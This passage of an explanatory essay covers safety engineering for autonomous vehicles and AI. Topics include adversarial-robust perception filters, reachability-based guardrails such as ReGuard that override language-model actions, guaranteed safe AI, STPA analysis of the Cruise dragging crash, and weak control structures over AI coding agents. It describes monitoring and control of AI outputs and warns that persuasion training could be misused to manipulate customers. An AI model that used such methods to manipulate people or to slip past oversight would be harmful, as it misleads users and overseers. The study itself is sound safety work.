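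In a second experiment, a vehicle in a 10 × 10 metre area estimated its position from its distances to four landmarks. An attacker could alter each distance by up to 0.05. GUARDIAN kept the vehicle inside the area in all 20 runs with each of two landmark arrangements, but a standard reachability filter did not always do so. The attack caused larger errors when most of the landmarks lay along a diagonal, because they gave repeated information in one direction and little in the other. GUARDIAN's range widened where the vehicle was most vulnerable, and the filter became more cautious there.

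The third experiment compared GUARDIAN with three earlier filters on a machine that moved along a line, with sensor readings that were more sensitive to error near one end. One filter was equally cautious at both ends, another was more cautious than GUARDIAN, and the third let the machine leave the safe set. When the researchers doubled the error, all three performed worse, and one could no longer find a permitted command. GUARDIAN kept the machine safe. The earlier filters were not designed for attacks, so the experiment does not show that they are worse at handling ordinary sensor noise.

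These results support the theorem, but the test problems are much smaller than driving. The runway images had only 8 × 16 pixels. The method computes its safe set by Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, so it suits only machines with few variables. The proof covers machines with one control or with controls that engineers can treat separately, which excludes a van, because its steering and brakes affect each other.

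The proof also requires a firm limit on the network's ordinary error. Rober and colleagues assume engineers can determine and confirm this limit after training, since verification covers only the additional error from an attack. If the limit comes from conformal prediction, the final guarantee is statistical and may not hold when the ordinary error exceeds the limit.

### Does the proof concern the right danger?

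A fallen tree, a new kind of vehicle or a shadow across the road changes thousands of pixels by far more than two steps in 255. A network can be provably robust to every tiny change and still fail to recognise any of these things. The specification used in such a proof leaves out most of what endangers people on the road. When a test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, for example, nobody had tampered with its images.

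Proofs about pixels cover sensor noise and some deliberate attacks, and without them a filter such as GUARDIAN could not limit the effect of either. But a larger ε would not solve the problem, because a set of images large enough to include a fallen tree would also include images in which a pedestrian had disappeared, and no network should give the same answer for all of them.

One reply is to verify the network against semantic perturbations, which change the scene rather than individual pixels. Engineers can attach the network to a second network that generates images from a few numbers, such as the distance to a vehicle and four values that control the surroundings. They then prove that a property holds across a range of those numbers. The 2026 competition included 21 such cases, in which the network's distance estimate had to stay close to the distance used to generate the image. The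 best tools proved the property in eight cases and found counterexamples in 12.

This is much closer to what a braking filter needs, but the ranges are still small. In another task, on indoor camera movement, α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 cases, but the examples given are movements of a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of 0.00025 degrees. The proof for generated images also covers only scenes that the generator can produce, which probably excludes fallen trees if its training images contained none.

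Another option is to add sensors that work differently. A laser measures distance directly and can detect a tree without classifying it, as in Perception Simplex. As with separately written programs, the benefit depends on how often the sensors fail together. If a camera and a laser each miss one obstacle in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will miss the same obstacle one time in a million. But if one obstacle in 10,000 appears in rain heavy enough to blind both, they will miss at least that many together, which is about a hundred times worse. Similarly, extra measurements add little if they repeat the same information, as GUARDIAN's landmark experiment illustrates.

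The company can restrict the operational design domain. If the van drives only in one district, by day and without snow, its later journeys will be more like its calibration journeys, and exchangeability becomes a more reasonable assumption. Engineers can also lower the speed limit. At 10 m/s the van needs only 6.25 metres to stop, so it could still avoid an obstacle reported at 40 metres even if that distance were an overestimate by 16 metres.

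Restricting the van to certain conditions works only if it can tell when those conditions no longer hold. Nightfall is easy to detect and a map shows the district boundary, but detecting a gradual loss of visibility may require one of the detectors whose misses nobody can bound. Even inside the district, the van can meet obstacles it may not recognise, such as a fallen tree or a new type of vehicle. For those cases the company depends on sensors that can detect an obstacle without recognising it, and on a speed low enough to allow for the sensors' errors.

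## Extending control theory to language models and AI in general

A filter for the braking car needs a speed, a distance and an equation that relates them to the brakes. Engineers have no such equation for a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. These models now advise drivers, choose a robot's next skill and issue steering commands. The effect of a sentence often depends on how a person reacts to it, and nobody has an equation for that reaction either.

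When a language model directs a robot, checking the model's text is not enough. Suppose a robot is told to find a cup, wash it and put it away, but its gripper closes without securing the cup. The model's list of steps may still be sensible. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that use learned models, points out that completing a task depends on physical effects, not on a plausible sequence of actions.

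### A conversation as a game

*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) applies the idea of a safe set to conversations. In its example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. The advice "Take a bowl" is harmless unless the child then puts a metal bowl in the microwave. The harm comes some time after the action that made it possible, as it does when a car accelerates towards stopped traffic.

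They define safety as always meeting a person's critical needs, such as not being injured or financially ruined. They treat these needs as constraints, unlike values, which a system should satisfy as well as it can.

The AI has an internal state z, the numbers in which its network encodes the conversation and anything else it has observed. It chooses an output, the person responds, and z changes. A function ℓ(z) measures how far the situation is from failure. The designers also set limits on how the person might respond. The value of a state is then

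V(z) = max over the AI's strategies, min over the person's allowed responses, of the lowest ℓ ever reached

The safe set contains the states in which V is at least zero. If no person is involved and ℓ is the braking car's distance from the obstacle, V is the distance left after an emergency stop, the same quantity as h in the braking filter. The calculation treats the person as an opponent because it has to cover the worst response the designers allow for.

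The filter checks each output the language model proposes and replaces it if a fallback strategy could not keep the conversation safe after that output. Bajcsy and Fisac prove that if the system starts in a state the monitor classifies as safe, it will never enter the failure set, whatever the language model proposes. The proof assumes that the monitor correctly predicts whether the fallback will work and that the person gives only allowed responses.

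It is hard for designers to choose which user responses to allow for. If they allow for a child who ignores instructions, even telling the child to "take a microwave-safe bowl" is unsafe, and the chatbot may be unable to help at all. If they assume that everyone follows instructions, the theorem's guarantee does not cover a child who ignores them.

A deeper problem is that the failure set consists of states in which the AI itself estimates that someone may have been harmed. A chatbot that makes a racist remark may get no sign of the remark's effect on the reader, so the theorem could hold even though the harm occurred. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest four ways to tell the AI what counts as failure: rules set by designers and society, common sense from its training data, direct feedback from users, and inference from users' behaviour. As anecdotal evidence for the common-sense approach, they report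 that GPT-4 recognised a metal bowl in a microwave as a hazard.

Their paper contains a theorem and a research plan, but no working filter. They expect learned components to allow only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, which do not rule out very rare disasters. They also expect these assurances to improve as AI models do. That is plausible for common hazards, but a better model may still miss a harm that leaves no trace in the conversation.

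### A guardrail trained on outcomes

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) describes such a filter, ReGuard, which Bajcsy and Fisac later helped to build. Most existing guardrails for language models classify proposed outputs as safe or unsafe and block the unsafe ones. But when a car is heading for an obstacle, a model that refuses to steer it can cause a crash.

ReGuard is itself a small language model, with about a billion weights. It reads a text description of the situation and gives each possible action a score Q, which estimates how close to failure the system will come if it takes that action now and the safest available actions afterwards. Pandya and colleagues trained it in simulators by trial and error. After each action, the simulator calculated the true margin, such as the metres to the nearest obstacle or the dollars left in a budget. Training moved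 Q towards

(1 − γ)ℓ′ + γ × min(ℓ′, best Q available in the next state)

where ℓ′ is the margin just after the action. The constant γ was 0.99, and keeping it below 1 helps the training settle on an answer. If it were exactly 1, the target would be the smaller of the two terms in brackets. For example, if an action leaves the car 3 metres from an obstacle, and the best later steering brings it within half a metre, the target is 0.5. If even the best steering ends in a collision, the target is negative, although the car has not yet hit anything.

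ReGuard uses the same scores as both monitor and recovery policy. It allows a proposed action if its score is positive and otherwise replaces it with the highest-scoring action. For driving, the training also covered reaching the goal and took 66 hours on one graphics card.

In the driving simulation, a car moved at a constant speed past two round obstacles. At each step the system could steer left, steer right or go straight, and it could not brake. Pandya and colleagues chose this task because they could compute a nearly ideal filter for comparison, and they do not propose that language models should drive cars. They first let each system steer by itself:

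| System | Trained for the task | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-ideal filter that knows the car's true position | Yes | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Language model rewarded for matching that filter's choices | Yes | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | Yes | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Language model rewarded when another language model judged its choice safe | Yes | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | No | 39.5% | 59.4% |
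| GPT-4o | No | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| Three other general language models | No | 22–23% | 70–77% |

Using only text, ReGuard performed almost as well as the near-ideal filter. It beat GPT-5 by a wide margin, partly because it was trained on this task and GPT-5 had little opportunity to reason. The comparison with the model trained on another model's judgements is more informative, because both models were trained for the task but only ReGuard learned from what happened to the car.

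ReGuard was much worse at recognising danger than at steering. It approved 99 per cent of the actions from which it would have recovered, but also 44 per cent of those from which it failed to recover. It therefore overestimated its ability to rescue the car, which is more dangerous in a safety filter than underestimating it.

The team then used ReGuard as a filter around other language models, without retraining it for each one. They compared it with a version of the existing guardrail LlamaGuard that they had trained to predict whether the next action would cause an immediate crash. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation when it detected danger, whereas a moving car cannot stop instantly. The cars it guarded reached the goal no more often than unguarded ones. Adding a good recovery policy to LlamaGuard hardly helped, because the warning came too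 late for the car to turn away. ReGuard gave the highest success rate with every model.

The online shopping test was much smaller, with eight starting carts. The system had to bring each cart below $50 and could remove at most five items before checkout. ReGuard succeeded with seven carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. The model the team built ReGuard from succeeded with five.

In the last simulation, ReGuard advised a driver played by another language model. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct steering action, so this tested whether it could phrase the advice so that the driver would follow it. With ReGuard advising only when it predicted danger, the driver reached the goal in 64.2 per cent of runs, compared with 44.9 per cent when driving alone. A second simulated driver, who followed only advice that seemed urgent, improved from 26.4 to 41.6 per cent. ReGuard intervened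 in 62 per cent of steps for the first driver and 72 per cent for the second. A human driver might find such frequent advice intolerable.

For the driver who wanted urgency, ReGuard emphasised the danger and put the recommended action in capital letters, which is useful when there is an obstacle ahead. But a company could use similar training to find the words that make a customer spend more, and Bajcsy and Fisac warn that their methods could be misused to manipulate people in this way.

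Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee for ReGuard. They note that engineers could add one afterwards with conformal prediction, but this would give a reliable estimate of ReGuard's failure rate without reducing it. The method also needs a simulator that identifies harm correctly. Distances and amounts of money are easy to calculate, but for many uses of language models, nobody has a simulator that can detect whether a person has been harmed.

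### Redefining stability, robustness and sensitivity

In *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) start from the properties that control engineers test for. They want definitions that apply to any AI system built from data, including the van's pedestrian detector. They call this approach "data control".

They describe a system by P(Y|X), the probability of each output Y given an input X. In a static system, such as many object detectors, this relationship never changes. A non-stationary system adapts the relationship to the current input but keeps no memory between uses. They put ordinary transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in this class. A dynamic system has a memory that earlier inputs have changed, so engineers cannot analyse it without considering its history. A dynamic system that passes a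 test today may therefore respond differently to the same input tomorrow.

They then define three properties:

- A system is *robust* if P(Y|X) stays the same throughout a stated range of conditions, such as a certain amount of sensor noise.
- It is *sensitive* if P(Y|X) changes by roughly the right amount when something relevant changes, for example when a child on the pavement turns towards the road.
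- A dynamic system is *stable* if, after a disturbance, the change in P(Y|X) from one step to the next never grows.

The definition of sensitivity fills a gap, because a network that gives the same answer for every image is useless but would still pass a test of robustness alone.

The definition of stability is weak because it allows a system's output to drift steadily. It requires that D(t + 1) ≤ D(t), except when the circumstances change, where D(t) measures the difference between the output probabilities at step t and those one step earlier. If a distance estimate rises by one centimetre in every frame while its spread stays the same, D is constant and the system counts as stable. Yet at ten frames a second, the estimate will be 10 metres too high after 100 seconds. The mathematician Lyapunov's classical condition, which inspired this definition, would exclude such a drift because it measures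 how far a system is from its resting point.

Ullrich and colleagues illustrate their definitions with examples from automated driving and leave a comprehensive analysis to future research. They do not show that the properties make a system safer. Designers still have to list the conditions a system should ignore and those it should respond to, and decide how strong each response should be.

One of the monitoring proposals depends less on these definitions. The van would compare its recent predictions of other road users' movements with their actual movements, and drive more cautiously after large errors. It would not need to determine whether its network was wrong or a cyclist had behaved unpredictably.

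### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, sets the more demanding goal of giving AI systems a quantitative safety guarantee, built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, the specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and the verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the model. In the braking filter, the equation of motion is the world model, the rule against touching the obstacle is the specification, and the proof that the safe set is forward invariant provides the verification. The paper proposes developing these three parts for far more general systems.

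The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification, but it can leave out the rest. It should err on the side of caution where possible. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes such models as challenging to construct and lists ways to reduce what engineers have to verify. For example, they could extract part of what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that they can prove correct. This should work better for steering a rocket than for recognising a face, since a physicist can write down the rules for the former but not for the latter.

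The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed this idea with £59 million through Safeguarded AI, a programme that began in 2024. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verified "gatekeeper".

The programme has since changed direction. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the agency cancelled an £18 million award for machine-learning research because Dalrymple, then the programme's director, expected general AI models to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. The money went instead to software tools that AI systems can use to write mathematical models and proofs. The programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), gives a further reason for the change. Nora Ammann, who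 now directs the programme, considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before.

The first applications are in cybersecurity. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA invites proposals until 31 October 2026 for security software whose main properties have machine-checked proofs. A separate team will attack each finished system. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between parts of a power grid or water system. The revised plan still includes physical systems with neural controllers, but the programme is due to end in 2027.

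### The dispute over proof

The first objection to extending formal guarantees to open-ended AI is that the world is hard to model. For an assistant that talks to millions of people, the model would have to include how they might react, and nobody knows the full range of possible reactions. Writing the specification is just as difficult, because even a flawless proof doesn't close the semantic gap between the specification and what people intend. For example, a proof that the Mars lander's software met its requirements would probably not have saved the craft.

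Defenders can reply that a conditional guarantee is still valuable to engineers. If the proof is correct, a failure can occur only when one of its stated assumptions is false, so engineers know what to check before release and what to monitor afterwards. They can't learn this from ReGuard's failure rate of 18.8 per cent. Testing also cannot replace proof for very rare disasters, because the tests would take too long. AI systems are getting better at finding proofs, and people don't have to trust the AI that found one, because a small, separate program can check it.

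Making proofs easier to produce still does not make their assumptions true. Ammann accepts that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. Her programme also plans monitors that detect when observations contradict the model. These would help on a wet road, where the van can measure how well it is braking, but less in a conversation where the AI cannot observe the harm.

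ARIA's change of direction does not settle the dispute. The programme chose software for its first demonstrations, which sceptics can cite, but it did not claim that guarantees for physical systems had proved impossible.

Much depends on whether engineers can describe what the surroundings might do accurately, yet narrowly enough to leave the system useful. They can do this quite well for a firewall, because its designers define exactly which messages it may pass. They can also do it for a car's brakes if they allow for bad roads, but they do not yet know how to do it for a conversation with a child. The parcel company could therefore let a language model plan deliveries or answer customers' questions, and keep a conventional filter between any driving command and the brakes.

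Even where the mathematics works, someone has to choose how much risk the specification permits. Ammann treats this choice as both social and technical, and her programme has sought proposals from economists, lawyers and political scientists on how the people affected could take part in it.

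## Companies and regulators as part of the control system

A braking filter can keep a car safe only if it has the right rule to enforce, accurate information about the car's state and brakes that respond. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson applies the same reasoning to organisations. She argues that accidents happen when nobody adequately enforces the constraints that keep a system safe, and that a broken part is only one way this can happen. The parcel company's managers control the van by choosing its streets and deciding when to release new software. A regulator controls the company through permits and recalls, and lawmakers decide what powers the regulator has. Leveson calls this hierarchy the safety control structure.

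Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies her work to AI. He sets out four conditions for control, which apply to people and organisations as well as to software:

- **Goal:** the controller has objectives and safety constraints to enforce.
- **Action:** it can change the state of what it controls.
- **Observability:** it can find out what that state is.
- **Model:** it has a good enough model of how the controlled process behaves. A person who supervises an AI system also needs a model of how the AI behaves.

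Accidents often occur because the controller's model does not match reality. The Mars lander's software, for example, treated a signal from an unfolding leg as a sign that the craft had landed.

Dobbe uses this approach to look beyond the last mistake before an accident. In May 2016, a Tesla driver in Florida died when neither he nor the car's Autopilot braked for a lorry crossing the road. Tesla stressed that drivers had to stay attentive. US accident investigators found that the Tesla driver and the lorry driver had both made errors. They also found that Tesla's design let people stop paying attention for long periods, and that the system was not designed to identify a crossing lorry. Dobbe concludes that Tesla should either make such lorries detectable or restrict the vision system to situations where its errors cannot create a hazard.

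In Dobbe's other main example, Dutch authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm that classified people by risk. Many families fell into debt and some lost their homes. He argues that the authorities should have modelled what a false accusation would do to a family, and given families a proper way to challenge one. An appeal would have protected the family and alerted the authorities to the algorithm's mistakes.

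### How STPA works

Leveson's method of hazard analysis is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. Engineers can apply it to the parcel company's van in four steps.

Engineers first list the losses they want to prevent, such as a death or serious injury. They then identify hazards, which in this method are states of the system that lead to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. For example, the van might move while somebody is underneath it. They turn each hazard into a constraint, in this case that the van must not move until it has confirmed that nobody is there.

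Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of every controller, the commands it can give and the feedback it receives. The diagram should include the remote operators, the managers and the regulator as well as the driving software.

In the third step, they look for unsafe control actions. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous if the controller

- did not give it,
- gave it,
- gave it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or
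- stopped it too soon or continued it too long.

Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor collision, but it is dangerous if a person is under the van.

Finally, the engineers look for causes. The driving software might command the van to pull over because a sensor cannot detect what is under the van, because the software has misclassified the collision or because a remote operator's warning arrives too late. They change the design to remove these causes and, as *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes, repeat the analysis on the new control structure.

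### The Cruise crash: the vehicle's loop

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was crossing a junction in San Francisco beside a human-driven Nissan. A pedestrian had entered the crosswalk ahead against a red signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan, which hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with severe injuries. The police found the Nissan's driver, who had fled, most at fault.

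In the vehicle's control loop, the driving software sent commands to the steering, motor and brakes. Cameras, laser sensors and wheel sensors sent information back, from which the software updated its model of the surroundings. Remote assistants in Arizona could also see video and advise the car, but the software did not have to wait for them. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from an engineering analysis by the consultancy Exponent. His timeline contains all four types of unsafe control action:

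| Type | What happened | Cause in the feedback or model |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The car did not slow down while the pedestrian crossed its lane, but accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph | A learned component predicted that she would be out of the way in time |
| Too late | She re-entered the lane 0.78 seconds before impact, and the software commanded braking about half a second later | The software had lost reliable track of her and reacted only to an unidentified obstacle |
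| Given when unsafe | The car began to pull over 0.05 seconds after stopping | The software had classified the collision as a side impact |
| Continued too long | The car kept moving for about seven seconds | A camera showed her legs, but the software did not identify them as a person's |

Cruise later wrote that its car had "unavoidably" struck her. But according to Exponent's analysis, the car could have avoided hitting her by braking as soon as she entered its lane.

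The most important feedback the software lacked was the pedestrian's position after the impact. Without it, the software carried out a manoeuvre meant to make the situation safer. The car stopped early only because her body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a problem with the car's movement. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so a search for broken parts would have missed the cause.

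The remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving again. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), also by Koopman, points out that the car could have avoided the dragging entirely by waiting for their confirmation. He suggests that Cruise's designers may have made the car clear the road quickly because stranded robotaxis had attracted so much criticism, in which case an attempt to reduce one hazard contributed to another.

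### The Cruise crash: the regulators' loop

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) controlled Cruise mainly through its permit to operate driverless cars. The federal regulator, NHTSA, could investigate defects that might lead to a recall. Both depended on Cruise for much of their feedback, which came through crash reports, meetings and video.

Information moved slowly even inside the company. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood, and the remote assistants had seen the car pulling over, but Cruise's response team at first classified the crash as minor. At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer who had examined the remote assistants' data told colleagues that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath.

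Cruise (2024) commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what happened next and filed the firm's report with a California regulator. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise's main meetings with officials on 3 October. While preparing for the NHTSA meeting, a company lawyer called it the "biggest issue". Cruise's staff planned to play a full video instead of describing the dragging, but connection problems disrupted the video in three meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left it out of its written crash reports to NHTSA after one day and ten days.

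NHTSA received the full video that afternoon. San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials had also seen it and discussed the dragging with Cruise. But the DMV, which could suspend the permit, said Cruise had not told it about the dragging and that it had found out from another agency. Cruise showed the DMV the full video in mid-October. The DMV suspended the permit on 24 October, and in early November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles.

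The DMV therefore had a goal and the power to act, but lacked an accurate model of the crash. Cruise's managers had the information and did not act on it. On 3 October, engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until the cars could better detect people under or very near them. Chief executive Kyle Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", and he and another executive kept the cars running. The cars continued to operate in California for three weeks.

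Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that Cruise had intentionally misled them. The firm was working for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators. It could not determine conclusively which video the DMV had been shown. Koopman advises readers to assume that the firm's report presents Cruise as favourably as possible. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation.

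A regulator is equally uninformed whether a company leaves out facts by mistake or deliberately, but the two call for different remedies. Penalties can deter deception. To guard against mistakes, a regulator could require companies to send the complete vehicle data and a written account of every movement after an impact, so that it doesn't have to rely on somebody remembering to mention the facts. Several agencies could share the information they receive. Compensation claims also provide feedback, because they can make dangerous decisions expensive for the company.

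### How warning signs become normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term *normalisation of deviance* for the way people gradually come to accept warning signs as normal. Her main case was the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had found damage to rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets after earlier flights. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable, until a seal failed in January 1986 and seven astronauts died.

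In control terms, the standard for judging new events has moved. Suppose the parcel company investigates its vans' near misses only when they rise by more than 5 per cent from one month to the next. Near misses could increase by almost 80 per cent in a year without triggering an investigation. A fixed limit would reveal the trend, unless managers raised it whenever the vans reached it.

Before October 2023, Cruise's cars had repeatedly obstructed emergency services, and one had collided with a fire engine in August, injuring a passenger. The DMV then asked Cruise to reduce its operations. Koopman considers these incidents ample warning that the company had removed its safety drivers too early. The incidents fit the pattern of normalisation, but they do not show that Cruise's managers had stopped seeing the danger. The managers may have recognised it and carried on for commercial reasons,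 which is how Koopman interprets the removal of the drivers.

AI developers may be open to a similar drift. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses published policies, laws and research to examine how a typical developer might control AI agents that write the developer's code. In the resulting control structure, reviewers check each code change separately, but nobody is named as responsible for the rules that the checks enforce. A series of individually acceptable changes could therefore weaken security without anyone noticing the total effect. The published policies also name someone who can expand an AI system's use, but nobody with matching authority to restrict it. Developers may have such people without disclosing it, but outsiders cannot check.

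### Does STPA find more than other methods?

Carlucci and colleagues applied two related methods, STECA and FRAM, alongside STPA. STECA is used to find gaps in a written description of how an organisation is supposed to work, and it produced about 50 findings. STPA highlighted delays, since a command to stop an AI agent is useless if it arrives after the damage. FRAM is used to study how ordinary variations in daily work combine, and it showed how safeguards could gradually lose their independence. The results complement each other, but the team did not count the hazards that only one method found.

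In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) used SHARD and then STPA to analyse a two-armed robot that holds patients in position during breast X-rays. SHARD involves working out what would happen at each step if an action were missing, unprompted, early, late or wrong in value. It led them to require that the patient be ready and the arms still before an X-ray. STPA led to safeguards against radiographers confirming a step too early or responding too slowly to a patient's discomfort.

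This comparison was unfair because the team deliberately limited STPA to human errors and left technical faults to SHARD. But the combined analysis produced a useful rule that the robot must recheck the patient's position after any interruption or unexpected movement, and a similar rule could have kept the Cruise car still.

*From Silos to Systems* (2024) used text-to-image AI models to compare STPA with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which identifies how each part or step could fail. STPA was more structured and covered hazards arising from how a company organises its development work. All these studies give reasons to use STPA alongside other methods, but none measured what proportion of real hazards it finds.

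### Probabilities, judgement and completeness

STPA does not calculate how likely an accident is. FMEA at least scores each failure numerically for likelihood, severity and difficulty of detection. Without such numbers, the parcel company may struggle to decide which of several hundred dangerous scenarios to fix first, or whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Dobbe replies that a single probability can hide the individual scenarios and the safeguards each one needs. Carlucci and colleagues add that nobody can calculate a meaningful probability for a catastrophic loss of control over AI, because it has never happened and there is no agreed way to divide it into measurable steps.

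Cruise stated that this was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. At the human rate in Waymo's comparison, human drivers would have injured about two pedestrians over that distance, with about an even chance of injuring no more than one. Cruise's record was therefore too short to show whether its cars were safer than human drivers, and it could not show that they might drive off with someone underneath. STPA can identify that kind of hazard, but it cannot estimate how often it would happen. Road vehicles produce enough crash data for a company to use both crash statistics and STPA, so it has little excuse for relying on only one.

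The results also depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would probably draw different control structures and find different hazards, but argue that others can challenge each judgement because the method records it. This helps only if the others do not share the same assumptions. Some Cruise employees described the events leading up to the crash as an "insane hypothetical". An analyst using STPA would have needed only to ask when pulling over could be dangerous, not to foresee the Nissan. That question makes it easier to think of a person under the car, though it is impossible to know whether Cruise's engineers would have thought of this before the crash.

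Analysts also cannot prove that they have found every hazard. Even if they work through every command in the diagram, they will miss dangers involving a person, organisation or condition they left out. Larger diagrams soon become unmanageable. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) warns that the number of items can grow exponentially. If ten yes-or-no conditions affect whether a command is safe, analysts have 1,024 combinations to consider, and four ways the command could be unsafe in each.

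STPA has the same difficulty with learned components as the engineering standards do, because current hazard analysis methods treat a neural network as a single closed box (*UniSTPA*, 2025). STPA can establish that a car must not move when someone is underneath it, but not how reliably the network detects that person.

Neither STPA nor other methods of hazard analysis can prove that every hazard has been found, but the constraints that STPA produces can cover hazards that nobody has listed. For example, if a car must stay still after hitting a person until a remote operator confirms that it is safe to move, the rule protects that person whether they fell into the car's path or were knocked there by another car or a bicycle. The rule also means that more cars will block the road, sometimes in front of an ambulance, so the company and the regulator have to decide how long a car may wait and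 who can order it to move.

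## Turning the legal duty of care into a rule a machine can follow

A rule that a car must stay still after hitting someone is simple to program, but most of a driver's legal duties are much less exact. In *Blyth v Birmingham Waterworks* (1856), an English court measured negligence against what a prudent and reasonable person would do. Human drivers learn what this means on the road from instruction, experience and other people's reactions, whereas a braking filter must be given a distance in metres.

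### A following distance from first principles

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a self-driving technology company, proposed a way to calculate such distances. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), requires a car never to cause an accident and to allow for other people's reasonable mistakes. It does not require the car to avoid every accident, because a car surrounded by others cannot prevent all of them from hitting it. They present this as one interpretation of the duty of care, since human drivers also have to assume that others will behave within reasonable limits.

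RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

- Do not run into the car in front.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on your right of way if others fail to give it.
- Take care where you cannot see far.
- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

The first rule sets how far a car must stay behind the one in front. Suppose two cars are travelling in one lane, the rear car at speed vᵣ and the front car at v_f. In the model's worst case, the front car suddenly brakes at its maximum rate, B. The rear car may accelerate at up to A during its response time ρ, and then brakes at a rate of at least b until it stops.

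During the response time, the rear car travels vᵣρ + ½Aρ² and reaches a speed of vᵣ + ρA. It needs a further (vᵣ + ρA)²/(2b) to stop. The front car stops in v_f²/(2B). The gap at the start must cover the difference:

d = vᵣρ + ½Aρ² + (vᵣ + ρA)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

If the result is negative, d is zero. Comparing the two stopping points is enough because b is smaller than B. If the cars reach the same speed, the front car is slower from then on and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest at the start or at the end. If the front car is stationary and the rear car responds instantly, the formula reduces to v²/(2b), the stopping distance in the braking filter.

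In RSS, a gap shorter than d is "dangerous", and the rear car must then make a "proper response". It may accelerate at no more than A during the response time, and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stationary car may not move off while the gap is too short. Each dangerous period starts with just enough room to stop, so the rear car will never hit the front car as long as the front car does not reverse or brake harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a proof of this part of RSS in KeYmaera X, a program that checks mathematical proofs about moving systems.

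Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors extend the argument to lane changes, junctions and pedestrians. If everyone responded properly and the assumptions held, there would be no accidents. If an accident happens, the road user who did not respond properly is responsible for it.

### How hard should the car be prepared to brake?

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, A is 2 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². If b is 4 m/s², the formula gives 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. Other values of b change the result a great deal:

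| Least braking by the rear car (b) | Required gap | Time to cover the gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 40 m | 2.0 s | about 1,600 |
| 6 m/s² | 22 m | 1.1 s | about 2,700 |
| 8 m/s² | 13 m | 0.6 s | about 4,000 |

The last column assumes that every car is five metres long and keeps exactly the required gap.

The proof is valid for every row, provided the car can brake that hard, so engineers cannot use it to choose between rows. With b at 4 m/s², the parcel company's van can slow down fairly gently, but other drivers will keep moving into the 40-metre gap. With b at 8 m/s², more vehicles fit on the road, but the van may have to brake as hard as it can whenever the car in front does. That could injure an unbelted passenger, and a driver behind who reacts slowly might hit the van. Under RSS, that driver would be responsible, but the manufacturer's choice of b would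 have made the collision more likely. Choosing b therefore means deciding how much risk and inconvenience the van may reasonably impose on others.

The same question applies to the other numbers. The van cannot know how hard the car in front can brake. If that car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the van needs five more metres of gap. To allow for braking of any strength, the engineers would have to treat every car ahead as already stationary, which would lengthen the 40-metre gap to 65 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and argue that regulators should set the values, because these values determine what drivers may assume about each other. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) similarly argues that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

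### What became of the model in IEEE 2846

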